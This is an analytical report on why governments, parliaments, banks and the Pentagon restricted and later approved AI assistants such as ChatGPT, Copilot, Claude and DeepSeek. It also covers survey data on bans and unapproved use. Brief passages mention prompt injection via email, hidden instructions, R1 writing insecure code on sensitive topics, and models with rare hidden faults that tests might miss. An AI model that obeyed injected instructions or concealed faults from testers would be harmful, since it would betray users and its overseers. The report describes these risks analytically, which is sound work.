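404 Media's *Here’s the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use* reproduces the one-page announcement, which states that Copilot Chat runs in Microsoft's government cloud and meets federal and Senate security requirements. Copilot Chat receives only what a user puts into a prompt and does not search email, shared folders or internal drives on its own. This also reduces the risk of prompt injection through email.

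The memo gives no comparable assurances for Gemini or ChatGPT Enterprise, though it approves them for the same data. Outsiders also cannot check the claim about security requirements, because the Senate has not published its AI policy or its criteria for approval. The sergeant at arms did not answer FedScoop's questions about the process.

The two chambers also set different limits on Copilot. The Senate emphasised that its version could not search files, while the House was giving some staff a version that could. If both chambers based their decisions on evidence about the same supplier, they evidently had considerable room for judgement.

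### The European Parliament

The European Parliament switched off built-in AI features in February 2026. In an email to members, quoted in Slashdot's *EU Parliament Blocks AI Features Over Cyber, Privacy Fears*, it said that some features sent data off the device for tasks the device could have done itself. The extent of this sharing was "still being assessed", and the Parliament considered it safer to keep the features off until that was clear.

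The decision covered writing aids, text and web page summaries, and virtual assistants on Parliament-issued tablets and phones, but not ordinary email or calendar apps. The Next Web reported that the Parliament also urged members to check the AI settings on their own phones and declined to tell reporters which manufacturers' devices were involved. Like the House, the Parliament had taken this approach to technology other than AI, banning TikTok from staff devices in 2023 over similar concerns about data.

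In its email, the Parliament set no end date for the assessment and mentioned that the features keep changing and spreading to more devices, so the assessment might take longer. A pause like this can become a lasting ban without anyone deciding that it should.

Staff meanwhile used other tools. *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that by July 2026 about 2,100 people, roughly a fifth of the staff, used AI every day. Committee chairs complained about a surge in amendments that needed translating, recognisable drafting styles and references to laws that did not exist. Members and assistants were pasting draft laws into public chatbots, which the February decision did not cover.

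The Parliament responded by building its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, which was in testing that month and could have begun its rollout in September. It offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the French company Mistral. The test version includes open models and reaches ChatGPT and Claude through calls to outside services, according to Monitor's *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026), a Slovenian report. A draft law that a member gives to Claude through the hub therefore still leaves the Parliament. The hub adds a single route to these models, which the Parliament chooses and can presumably monitor.

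By November the concern had shifted further from leakage. The Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned members not to rely on AI for drafting laws while the Parliament prepared new rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*). She accepted that AI can help draft amendments but said members must remain personally responsible for every legislative decision (Kitson, 2026, *European Parliament President Metsola warns against using AI to draft laws*).

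The switch-off may well still be in force. The Parliament does not appear to have announced the end of its assessment or the return of the built-in features, and it has less reason to hurry now that it has approved its own platform as an alternative.

### Banks

Several of the world's largest banks restricted ChatGPT in February 2023, within about three months of its release. JPMorgan Chase restricted it for staff across the organisation. The decision was part of the bank's controls on third-party software, and no incident prompted it, according to Retail Banker International. Reports of similar steps at Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Bank of America, Deutsche Bank and Wells Fargo followed within days.

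The details, which Fortune's *Apple, Goldman Sachs, and Samsung among growing list of companies banning employees* sets out, suggest that few of these banks had examined ChatGPT closely:

- Citigroup and Goldman Sachs blocked it through automatic restrictions on third-party software.
- Deutsche Bank called its block standard practice for outside websites. It said that the aim was to prevent data leakage and that the block was no comment on how useful the tool was.
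- Bank of America put ChatGPT on an existing list of unauthorised apps, which also included WhatsApp, and told staff that new technology needed a review before they used it for business.

Banks had a recent reason to be strict about unapproved software. Over 2021 and 2022, US regulators had fined a dozen of them a total of more than $2 billion because employees used private messaging platforms without authorisation. After those fines, a compliance officer would have had enough reason to block a new website where staff could type client information, whatever they thought of language models.

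The reports suggest that the banks acted at almost the same time mainly because they had similar regulators and applied similar default rules to a product that had suddenly become popular. Even together, the six restrictions are therefore very weak evidence about the product.

Some companies outside banking imposed bans in response to an incident. The chief executive of Calix, a Californian telecommunications company, banned ChatGPT in April 2023 and cited Samsung's leak as the main reason. The banks had acted before that leak became public.

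Most of these banks were developing their own AI while they blocked the public site. Goldman Sachs was testing tools to sort documents and summarise company earnings calls, Deutsche Bank was an early partner for Google's generative AI, and JPMorgan mentioned in its 2022 annual report that it might build ChatGPT into its work. They were keen to use the technology but objected to uncontrolled access to it.

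JPMorgan opened an in-house portal called LLM Suite to staff in 2024. It began with a model from OpenAI, whose public website the bank had restricted, and the bank told CNBC that the arrangement protected its data and kept it out of model training. By September 2025 about 250,000 employees had access and about half of them used it daily, CNBC reported. Goldman Sachs opened its own assistant to the whole firm in June 2025, when about 10,000 employees were already using it, according to Reuters.

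Bankers have said little publicly about safety tests when explaining why they are relaxing their bans. Risk.net's *Banks must loosen up on ChatGPT use* reports that senior risk managers at an industry conference called the bans untenable because staff were using the tools in secret and banks that forbade them struggled to attract recruits. It gives data privacy and copyright as the most common reasons for the original bans. An in-house portal deals with the privacy concern but does much less about copyright, because the model's training material is the same however staff access it.

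### The Space Force and GenAI.mil

The US Space Force stopped its personnel from using web-based generative AI on government systems in September 2023, in a memo that Bloomberg reported the following month. In the memo, Lisa Costa, the service's chief technology and innovation officer, expected the technology to transform the workforce but cited the risks of data aggregation. For example, a dozen individually harmless questions about travel, spare parts and working hours might together reveal when a unit is preparing for an operation. The pause applied to tools that her office had not approved, so personnel could regain access if it approved them.

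Nicolas Chaillan, a former chief software officer of the Air Force and Space Force, objected that the pause was short-sighted and would put the United States years behind China. He also noted that the CIA had developed generative AI tools that met security standards, which suggested that the problem could be solved. These points are reasonable, but Chaillan had a business interest in the decision. He had founded Ask Sage, which sells generative AI to the government, and the pause cut off at least 500 of its users.

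Over the next two years the armed forces relied largely on their own tools. In June 2024 the Department of the Air Force, which includes the Space Force, opened an experimental chatbot called NIPRGPT on its unclassified network. At the start of the second Trump administration, about 80,000 people across the Defense Department were using generative AI, mostly through such in-house models, according to a senior official in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*.

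In December 2025 the department launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members, civilian staff and contractors access to commercial models, starting with Google's Gemini. The Space Force and the other services have since adopted it as their preferred platform. At the end of August 2026 the department added Grok and a version of ChatGPT, opening both to its 3 million personnel (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). ChatGPT arrived after months of security testing, according to Tucker (2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). Staff may use ChatGPT with controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which the government still restricts (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

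Uptake has been very high, but the published figures measure different things. Constantin (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*, reported 1.5 million daily users in June. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported almost 1.7 million users in early July. In September, James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million used generative AI nearly every day. Constantin's daily figure therefore looks more like a count of everyone who had ever logged in. Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, then reported a weekly figure larger than Mazol's total. The arrival of ChatGPT may explain part of the increase. Half a million is probably the safest estimate of how many people depend on the platform, and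 is still six times the number who used any generative AI before it.

The department's leaders wanted these numbers. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes the chief technology officer, Emil Michael, encouraging staff to use the platform. The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, called the spread of AI into everything frightening, but mainly because the department might run short of computing power. Mazol said the department would also extend frontier models to its secret and top-secret networks.

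None of this strictly contradicts the 2023 memo, because the Space Force forbade unapproved web tools and the department later approved some. Chaillan's criticism applies mainly to the delay. More than two years passed between the pause and a department-wide commercial platform, and there is no public record of how much of that time was spent assessing risk.

### Better evidence or more pressure

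| Case | What the restriction covered | Stated reason | Later position | Grounds given for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US House, ChatGPT, June 2023 | Free version banned; Plus limited to public text | Privacy features | On the approved list with Copilot, Gemini and Claude | Trials with dozens of offices |
| US House, Copilot, March 2024 | Commercial version on House Windows devices | Leakage to unapproved clouds | Up to 6,000 licences from September 2025; deal since extended | Legal and data protections; staff testing; savings; the AI race |
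| US Senate, 2023 | Three chatbots limited to research or non-sensitive data | "Moderate" risk | Three assistants approved for Senate data in March 2026 | Government cloud and security requirements, for Copilot |
| European Parliament, February 2026 | Built-in AI features on official devices | Extent of data sharing unknown | Apparently still off; own platform in testing by July | None yet |
| JPMorgan, February 2023 | ChatGPT, for staff across the bank | Normal controls on third-party software | In-house portal open to about 250,000 staff in 2025 | Protection of the bank's data |
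| US Space Force, September 2023 | Unapproved web-based generative AI on government systems | Data aggregation | GenAI.mil is the preferred platform | Security testing, for ChatGPT |

Institutions may have relaxed their rules because they learned that the tools were safer than they had feared. If so, we would expect them to have acted after tests, cited the results and permitted only what the tests covered. If they instead gave in to pressure to adopt the tools, we would expect their reasons to concern rivals, savings and impatient staff, and the timing to follow changes in politics or prices.

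There is plenty of evidence that institutions were under pressure to allow AI assistants. House insiders told the Post that the chamber moved quickly partly to keep pace with the executive branch, which it has to oversee. Johnson complained that the government was "crawling behind" industry, according to FedScoop. Bank risk managers raised recruitment as a concern. The European Parliament began building its own platform because members would not stop using public chatbots.

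But pressure alone does not explain the institutions' choices, which make sense only if people inside still cared where the data went. Unblocking the public websites would have been a cheaper and faster way to please impatient staff. Instead, JPMorgan built a portal, the Senate specified a government cloud, and the Pentagon spent months testing a special version of ChatGPT. The European Parliament apparently kept its built-in features off even as it prepared to offer the same suppliers' models by another route.

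The simplest reading is that pressure determined whether and roughly when institutions allowed assistants, and they chose which version to allow based on data protection. If so, the original bans were not necessarily mistakes. The House could consistently reject the commercial Copilot of 2024 and accept the product it licensed in 2025. Bans may even have encouraged suppliers to build safer versions. Microsoft told Axios in 2024 that its coming government tools would meet higher security requirements, though it had announced them before the House ban and had many other government customers to satisfy.

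An approval is weaker evidence of safety when the institution was under pressure to grant it. In the earlier Bayesian example, one approval cut the estimated chance that a tool was unsafe from 30% to about 10%. Suppose pressure leads institutions to approve 70% of unsafe tools and 90% of safe ones. An approval then cuts the estimate only to 25%. Approvals under pressure are also no more independent of one another than the bans were. The House, the Senate and the Pentagon all acted while the administration was promoting AI throughout government and suppliers were offering steep discounts.

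Neither explanation accounts for the risks missing from the institutions' public reasons for these reversals. They cited which cloud holds the data, who can see it and whether it is used to train a model, but no tests of how often the assistant invents facts or whether it obeys instructions hidden in an email. Meanwhile, the tools gained new powers. Some House staff have an assistant that can read their mailboxes, and Pentagon personnel had used GenAI.mil to create 100,000 agents by the spring of 2026. An institution can fully resolve its concern about data leaks and still know little about these newer risks.

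### Limits of the public record

The press learns of a ban when someone leaks a memo or an institution wants publicity, so most recorded cases involve famous institutions and dramatic reversals. An office that quietly blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and kept the block gets no coverage. Suppose 100 institutions impose a ban and 40 later lift it. If reporters cover half of the 40 but only a tenth of the other 60, readers will see 20 reversals and 6 lasting bans, and will conclude that about three quarters of bans are lifted when the true share is 40%.

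Institutions that never restricted assistants are also missing, so there is no comparison to show whether a ban prevented leaks. Reviews that ended in a refusal are mostly missing too, though they would best show whether safety evidence can outweigh pressure.

Even the known cases lack important information. Both chambers of Congress keep much of their AI policy private. House spending records do not show all the tools in use, and Senate records do not identify the main AI suppliers at all in the sample that POPVOX's *expenditure trend scan* examined. The stated reasons for a decision may also differ from the real ones. A security office has reason to describe its decision as a security matter, and a Speaker at a technology event has reason to talk about winning a race. Both could be sincere, but someone else who was never quoted could have made the decision because the budget allowed it.

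## Restrictions that turn on contracts, country of origin or politics

Bans based on a contract, a supplier's nationality or a political dispute are a useful test of whether a ban shows that an institution distrusts a tool, because the institution often keeps using the same model by another route. In April 2026 Goldman Sachs was using Anthropic's newest model and working with the company on cyber risks, according to Bloomberg's *Goldman Is Using Mythos, Working With Anthropic on Cyber Risks* (2026). The same month, it emerged that the bank had cut off its Hong Kong bankers from every Anthropic product. These two facts are hard to reconcile if a ban shows distrust of the tool.

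### Licence terms in Hong Kong

Goldman's Hong Kong staff had used Claude through an internal platform that offers several companies' models. *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (Arámburo, Li and Roantree, 2026) relays the Financial Times' explanation that the bank, after consulting Anthropic, read its contract strictly and concluded that employees in the territory should not use any Anthropic products. Gemini and ChatGPT stayed on the platform. Goldman declined to comment, and Anthropic told the newspaper only that Claude had never been officially "supported" in Hong Kong.

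JPMorgan removed Claude from its list of approved models for Hong Kong staff in June. The wording of Anthropic's usage terms prompted the decision, according to The Standard's *JPMorgan blocks Anthropic AI access for Hong Kong staff, FT reports* (2026). JPMorgan declined to comment, but FStech's *JP Morgan blocks Hong Kong staff from accessing Anthropic AI models* (2026) cites a source who traced the problem to Anthropic's ban on using its models in Greater China, including Hong Kong and Macau. Press accounts don't name the models that stayed on the list.

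The evidence for the contractual explanation is thin, since it comes mostly from anonymous sources speaking to one newspaper. State of AI's *First Goldman, Now JPMorgan Blocks Claude for Its Hong Kong Staff* (2026) reports that Reuters found its own source for Goldman's removal of Claude but could not verify the JPMorgan report. Still, the contractual explanation fits the facts better than the main alternative, data security. Reuters' *Goldman cuts access to Anthropic's Claude for Hong Kong bankers, source says* presents the decision in the context of banks' growing worries about data security, but those worries would also apply to ChatGPT and Gemini, and to Claude in Goldman's other offices.

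Politics may have influenced JPMorgan's timing. Days earlier, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the US government had ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company shut both off for every customer. That could have prompted the bank's lawyers to reread the contract. But JPMorgan removed Claude altogether, although the order covered only two models.

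If anyone showed distrust here, it was Anthropic, which did not want its models used in the region. A bank that read the contract this way would withdraw Claude from Hong Kong whether it thought the model safe or dangerous, so neither the first bank's withdrawal nor the second's should change an outsider's estimate of the model's safety. *JPMorgan cuts off Anthropic access for Hong Kong staff* (Stanciuc, 2026) suggests that two large banks reaching the same conclusion may be the start of an industry norm. If so, the norm would spread because banks learned of a licence term, not because they found a defect in Claude.

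Goldman's later limit on coding agents, from October 2026, depends on an employee's role rather than location (State of AI, *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders*, 2026). It followed a review of productivity and risk.

### DeepSeek and Chinese jurisdiction

Lawyers can rewrite a contract, but a company can't easily change which government it answers to. DeepSeek, from the Chinese city of Hangzhou, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and a week later its free app led Apple's download chart in the United States. Governments reacted almost at once:

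- Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek on 30 January to stop processing Italian users' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it.
- Taiwan told government agencies not to use DeepSeek on 31 January, and its premier announced a ban across the public sector three days later.
- Australia directed federal agencies on 4 February to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems.
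- Several South Korean ministries, including defence, blocked it the same week. The country's privacy regulator then suspended new downloads of the app for everyone.
- In the United States, the Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek in any capacity, and NASA blocked it. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia followed in February.

Three objections led to these decisions. One is about where the data is stored, since DeepSeek stated in its privacy policy that it kept users' data on servers in China.

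Another objection is about which state can demand the data. A 2017 Chinese law requires organisations to cooperate with the country's intelligence services. If DeepSeek moved its servers to Frankfurt, it would still be a Chinese company and might still have to hand over the data. This objection has little to do with DeepSeek's own benevolence or integrity, because even an entirely honest company could be unable to refuse.

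The remaining objection is that R1 avoids or slants answers on subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Some officials also feared that it might have subtler faults.

DeepSeek publishes R1's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it without DeepSeek's involvement. If a ministry ran it on machines cut off from the internet, nothing would be sent to China and DeepSeek would have none of the ministry's data to hand over, which resolves both objections about data. Running the model this way would also have avoided the harm from the database that DeepSeek left exposed in January 2025.

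Running a downloaded copy of DeepSeek's R1 does not address concerns about the model's behaviour, because the copy has had the same training. The American security company CrowdStrike tested downloaded R1 in 2025 and found that it wrote insecure code more often when a prompt mentioned a subject such as Tibet. Unlike users of the app, an institution with its own copy can test a fixed version and retrain it. Perplexity, an American AI company, released a retrained version of R1 in February 2025 that answers questions the original avoided. Neither testing nor retraining can rule out a hidden fault that appears only in rare circumstances.

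Running the full model also takes a server with several expensive chips. A small agency would probably have to rent one from a cloud provider and then trust that provider with its data.

Few of the bans clearly addressed running DeepSeek's weights privately. Italy's order concerned what DeepSeek did with people's data, so it did not prevent this. South Korea's suspension applied to the app. Australia's direction covers "products", a word broad enough to include downloaded weights, and the Navy's warning extended to the model itself. Staff elsewhere in the Defense Department could reportedly still use a DeepSeek model through Chaillan's company, Ask Sage, which did not connect to Chinese servers.

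Microsoft barred its employees from using DeepSeek's app while selling access to DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud. Its president, Brad Smith, told senators about the ban in May 2025, citing Chinese servers and the risk of propaganda.

Most of these bans came within three weeks of R1's release, which left little time to test the model. Taiwan had restricted Chinese technology in government since 2019 and would probably have banned DeepSeek regardless of how the model behaved. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, called his government's approach "country-agnostic", but an objection to foreign legal powers affects some countries' companies more than others. Italy can best claim to be even-handed, because its regulator had also blocked ChatGPT in 2023 and allowed it back about a month later, after OpenAI made changes.

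The bans are therefore fairly good evidence that governments distrusted DeepSeek's online service, but much weaker evidence that they distrusted the R1 model itself. A government that forbids even an offline copy may distrust the model, or it may find a ban on all DeepSeek products easier to enforce.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon had far more time to evaluate Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). By July 2025 Anthropic had high-level security approvals for cloud use, an agreement worth up to $200 million and, after 18 months of vetting, a Top Secret facility clearance. Its terms had always forbidden the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon had not treated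 these restrictions as a security risk.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil and the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

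On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem inconsistent, since a government that feared sabotage by a supplier would be unlikely to force it to keep supplying.

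After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its technology, and Hegseth formalized the designation on 3 March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) noted in an earlier ruling that no domestic company had received it before.

The Pentagon set out its reasons in a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its chief technology officer. A supplier shapes a model's behaviour through training and can change it in the next version. Anthropic had already refused to allow some lawful uses, and one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Michael concluded that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war.

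Anthropic answered that it had no means of doing so. It hands over a finished model, which it cannot then see into, change or switch off. A new version must pass tests by the Pentagon and its cloud providers before anyone uses it in operations. The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Before the ban, Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation abroad.

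Anthropic has the stronger argument about models already in use. The government produced no evidence of a back door and conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon's case is stronger on future versions, which it will need and which Anthropic will train. Tests should catch a new model that openly refuses orders, but they might miss one that fails only in rare situations. Any supplier's model could fail this way, but the government argued that Anthropic was different because the Pentagon did not trust the company.

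Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the Pentagon. He argues that the armed forces face real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. This is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon may do so. The argument does not depend on Claude being unsafe.

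The government's conduct is also hard to reconcile with fear of the tool. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." According to news reports cited in the court's order, the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, was deploying Mythos by April. Anyone who feared sabotaged code would surely have first forbidden contractors to use Claude to write software for national security systems. Yet according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers said that the California designation would not stop a contractor from doing so under a general licence.

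Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts, which issued conflicting rulings. In California, Judge Rita Lin set aside one designation on 27 August. The statute behind it concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she found no reasonable basis to think that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

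On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law behind it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that no bad motive is necessary, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic had no remote switch but said that the Pentagon could not rely on AI systems "trapped in amber".

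Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The law lists manipulation alongside sabotage and malicious tampering, and she took manipulation to mean deceptive acts, not the open enforcement of a contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the majority's reading could turn the law into a means of coercing contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, had supported Anthropic in the case, but Henderson voiced much the same worry about whichever company replaces Anthropic.

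The difference between the statutes explains only part of the disagreement. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, while the appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded it for refusing an essential contract term. Neither court attributed the ban to a failed test or a malfunction.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November, and the designation remained in force. Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

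Within about a week of Trump's order, the Treasury, the State Department, Health and Human Services, Veterans Affairs, the Office of Personnel Management and several other agencies cut off or suspended Claude. A State Department message gave the reason as "[p]er POTUS", meaning the president. Because these agencies were obeying an instruction, their bans, like copied bans, add no evidence about Claude.

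The Senate's case is less clear. The memo listing the assistants approved for Senate data came out about a week after the designation and omitted Claude without explanation. The headline of Firstpost's *US Senate approves use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot amid Anthropic row* (2026) suggests a connection, but Trump's order was addressed to federal agencies, which do not include Congress, and the House has approved Claude. The Senate may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with the president, or it may not have finished its review.

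### A procedure for classifying restrictions

The stated reasons for a restriction can be misleading, so it helps to ask which single change would be enough to end it. The four main candidates are new contract terms, a new host for the model, a settlement between the parties, and new safety evidence.

1. Establish exactly what the institution forbids, and whether it uses the same model elsewhere or by another route. If it does, it probably does not object to the model itself.
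2. Imagine each change happening alone. For example, suppose that Anthropic published excellent test results tomorrow but left its Hong Kong terms as they were. Goldman's lawyers would presumably still say no.
3. Check the answer against events. If the change has already happened and the restriction is still there, that change was not enough.
4. Count the restriction as evidence about the tool's safety only if new safety evidence could end it. If two changes would both be necessary, record both. If the institution has given no reason and its conduct offers no clue, leave the restriction unclassified.

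| Restriction | Change most likely to end it | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan, Claude in Hong Kong | New terms | Both banks work with Claude elsewhere |
| Italy, DeepSeek | New terms and compliance with European law | The regulator let ChatGPT return after changes |
| South Korea, DeepSeek downloads | New terms | Downloads resumed in April 2025 after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy |
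| Australia, Taiwan, South Korean ministries, US agencies and states, DeepSeek | A new host, and for some also safety evidence | Most objected to data reaching China; some also distrusted the model |
| Pentagon, Claude | A settlement | Years of use and security approvals did not prevent the ban |
| Other US agencies, Claude | A settlement, or a new presidential order | They acted on the president's instruction |
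| US Senate, Claude's absence from the list | Unknown | The memo gave no reason |

The Pentagon's case shows why the third step matters. Until 27 February, new terms would probably have settled the dispute, since Hegseth was offering to drop the matter if Anthropic signed. After a presidential order and two lawsuits, a revised clause might not be enough without a wider agreement. A court could also strike down the remaining designation. That would end the legal restriction, but it wouldn't change anyone's opinion of Claude or require the Pentagon to buy it.

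The procedure also works on the earlier cases. Changing the host ended the House's ban on Copilot, or at least removed the stated objection. New terms would probably resolve Microsoft's objection to Fable 5. The European Parliament's decision to switch off AI features comes closest to a restriction that evidence alone could end, though the missing evidence is about data flows rather than how well the features work.

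## How common bans are, whether staff obey them and what they cost

The case histories give little idea of how many ordinary employers ban AI assistants or whether staff comply. Surveys and network traffic records cover far more workplaces. Italy lost access to ChatGPT for a month in 2023, which also gives some idea of how much work is lost under a ban.

### Total bans and blocked applications

The best-known figure is that 27% of organisations had banned generative AI "for the time being". It comes from Cisco's *More than 1 in 4 Organizations Banned Use of GenAI* (2024), a survey of 2,600 privacy and security professionals in 12 markets. Narrower rules were much more common, with 61% of organisations limiting which tools staff could use and 63% limiting what data they could enter. Cisco sells network security, and the 27% figure is dated because the survey was published in January 2024.

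Cisco surveyed more than 5,200 professionals in September 2025 for its later report, *A Shifting Paradigm* (2026). The key findings include no figure for bans and instead cover how organisations govern AI, for instance through supplier contracts and committees. Three in four organisations now have such a committee.

The best recent comparison comes from Germany, where companies "only very rarely" prohibit generative AI entirely, according to ZEW's *Hardly Any Companies Forbid the Use of AI*. ZEW is an economic research institute, so it has no security products to sell. In manufacturing, 39% of companies tolerate the technology without clear guidelines, as do 22% in the information economy. Among firms with at least 100 employees, 65% of manufacturers and 87% of those in the information economy supply AI tools themselves. ZEW surveyed different people in one country, so its result does not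 measure a fall from Cisco's 27%. But the gap is wide enough to suggest that total bans have become much rarer, which fits the case histories.

Netskope, a company whose software monitors and blocks web traffic for employers, reports in its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report* that 90% of organisations block at least one AI application and that the average organisation blocks ten. It counts only active blocks, meaning rules that cover all users and are stopping people who try to open the application.

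The two figures measure different things, though either could be reported as the share of organisations that "ban AI". Netskope's 90% includes companies that block DeepSeek but give everyone Copilot. Cisco's 27% leaves those companies out but includes any that forbid all assistants in a memo and block nothing, which Netskope's figure would miss. Netskope's records also presumably come from its own customers, who have bought a blocking tool.

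Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026) interviewed leaders at 27 Australian water, energy and communications operators between December 2025 and April 2026 for *From Frontier to Shadow AI*. All 27 blocked DeepSeek, following government advice, so all would count as blocking AI by Netskope's measure. But hardly any had a total ban, because only a few blocked every tool they had not approved, and some of those did so after giving staff an approved one.

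In Netskope's records, 45% of organisations block ZeroGPT, more than block any other application. ZeroGPT is a website that estimates whether AI wrote a piece of text, not an assistant. Netskope says organisations block such sites because users often have to submit a whole document or source code. DeepSeek comes next at 43%, which Netskope attributes to worries about transparency, rapid changes in the service and which country's laws govern the data. Both explanations are plausible, but network records show only that a rule stopped someone, not the reason for the rule.

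Netskope advises employers to block an application completely if it is unsafe in every context or has no legitimate business use. We can learn little about trust from a block on an application that nobody needs. Employers seem much less willing to block the main assistants. Staff used ChatGPT at 77% of the organisations, so at most 23% had prevented all use of it, and some of those may have preferred another product. Grok was once among the most blocked applications, but by the end of 2025 staff at 28% of organisations were using it.

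Netskope also argues that blocking works. The number of AI applications it tracks rose from 317 to more than 1,600 in a year, while the number in use at the average organisation rose only from six to eight. Blocking may be part of the reason, though few employees would have wanted most of those 1,600 applications.

### How many staff use unapproved tools

Netskope's records show that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. Both groups include people who switch between the two kinds of account, whose share rose from 4% to 9%. This suggests that many people stop using their own accounts once they have an official one, and that some find the official one inconvenient or lacking in features. Some employers allow personal accounts, so not all of the 47% are breaking a rule, but a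 company's network records will usually miss what staff do on private phones.

The same records contain an average of 223 data policy violations per organisation per month, committed by 3% of AI users. A violation means that someone sent an AI application data that the employer's rules forbid sending to it, whether or not an outsider saw the data. The data was most often source code (42% of cases) or regulated data such as health and financial records (32%).

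Violations doubled in a year, but prompts from the average organisation rose sixfold, from 3,000 to 18,000 a month, so the rate fell from very roughly one violation per 27 prompts to one per 80. Netskope believes the true figures are worse, because half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for these applications and so detect no violations. That is a good reason to think the total is too low, but it explains the falling rate only if most of the new use was in organisations that don't check for violations.

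Surveys can detect behaviour that network records miss, but their results depend heavily on wording. In September 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) cited a finding that 71% of UK employees had used AI tools their employer had not approved. Infosecurity Magazine traces the figure to Microsoft. The survey company Censuswide questioned 2,003 employees in October 2025, according to Neowin's *Shadow AI use by UK employees saves billions*. The 71% had used an unapproved consumer tool at work at least once, and Microsoft's *Rise in ‘Shadow AI’ tools raising security concerns for UK organisations* reports that 51% still did so every week.

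"Unapproved" is also much broader than "banned", since it includes tools that nobody has reviewed and tools at companies with no policy. Digital Watch's *Unapproved AI tools boom in UK workplaces* reports that 41% of staff said they used such tools because they knew them from their private lives, and 28% because they had no approved alternative. Microsoft has an interest in these results because it sells employers an approved alternative.

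A 2025 global study of 48,000 people came closer to measuring disobedience. Canale and Soulis cite its finding that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that break their organisation's policies. Some of them may not have defied a ban, since pasting a client's name into an approved assistant may also break the rules. The study also found that 61% of employees had avoided revealing their use of AI, but people may hide permitted use too, for example to get credit for the work.

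Other surveys produce a wide range of figures:

- The news site Cybernews found that 59% of more than 1,000 US employees used unapproved tools, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows*. Among executives and senior managers the figure was 93%, so the people who set the rules may be the least likely to follow them.
- In a survey of 500 British business leaders for a design studio, 48% knew or suspected that their staff used unapproved tools, as Workplace Insight's *Use of unauthorised AI sparks security and compliance concerns for businesses* (2026) reports. If Microsoft's 71% is even roughly right, almost every company of any size has such staff, and about half of these leaders had not noticed.
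- The share of organisations that don't know whether staff use unapproved generative AI rose from 6.3% in 2025 to 17.6% in 2026, according to Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026). For agents it was 21.1%. AvePoint, which sells software for governing AI, commissioned the survey of 750 leaders.

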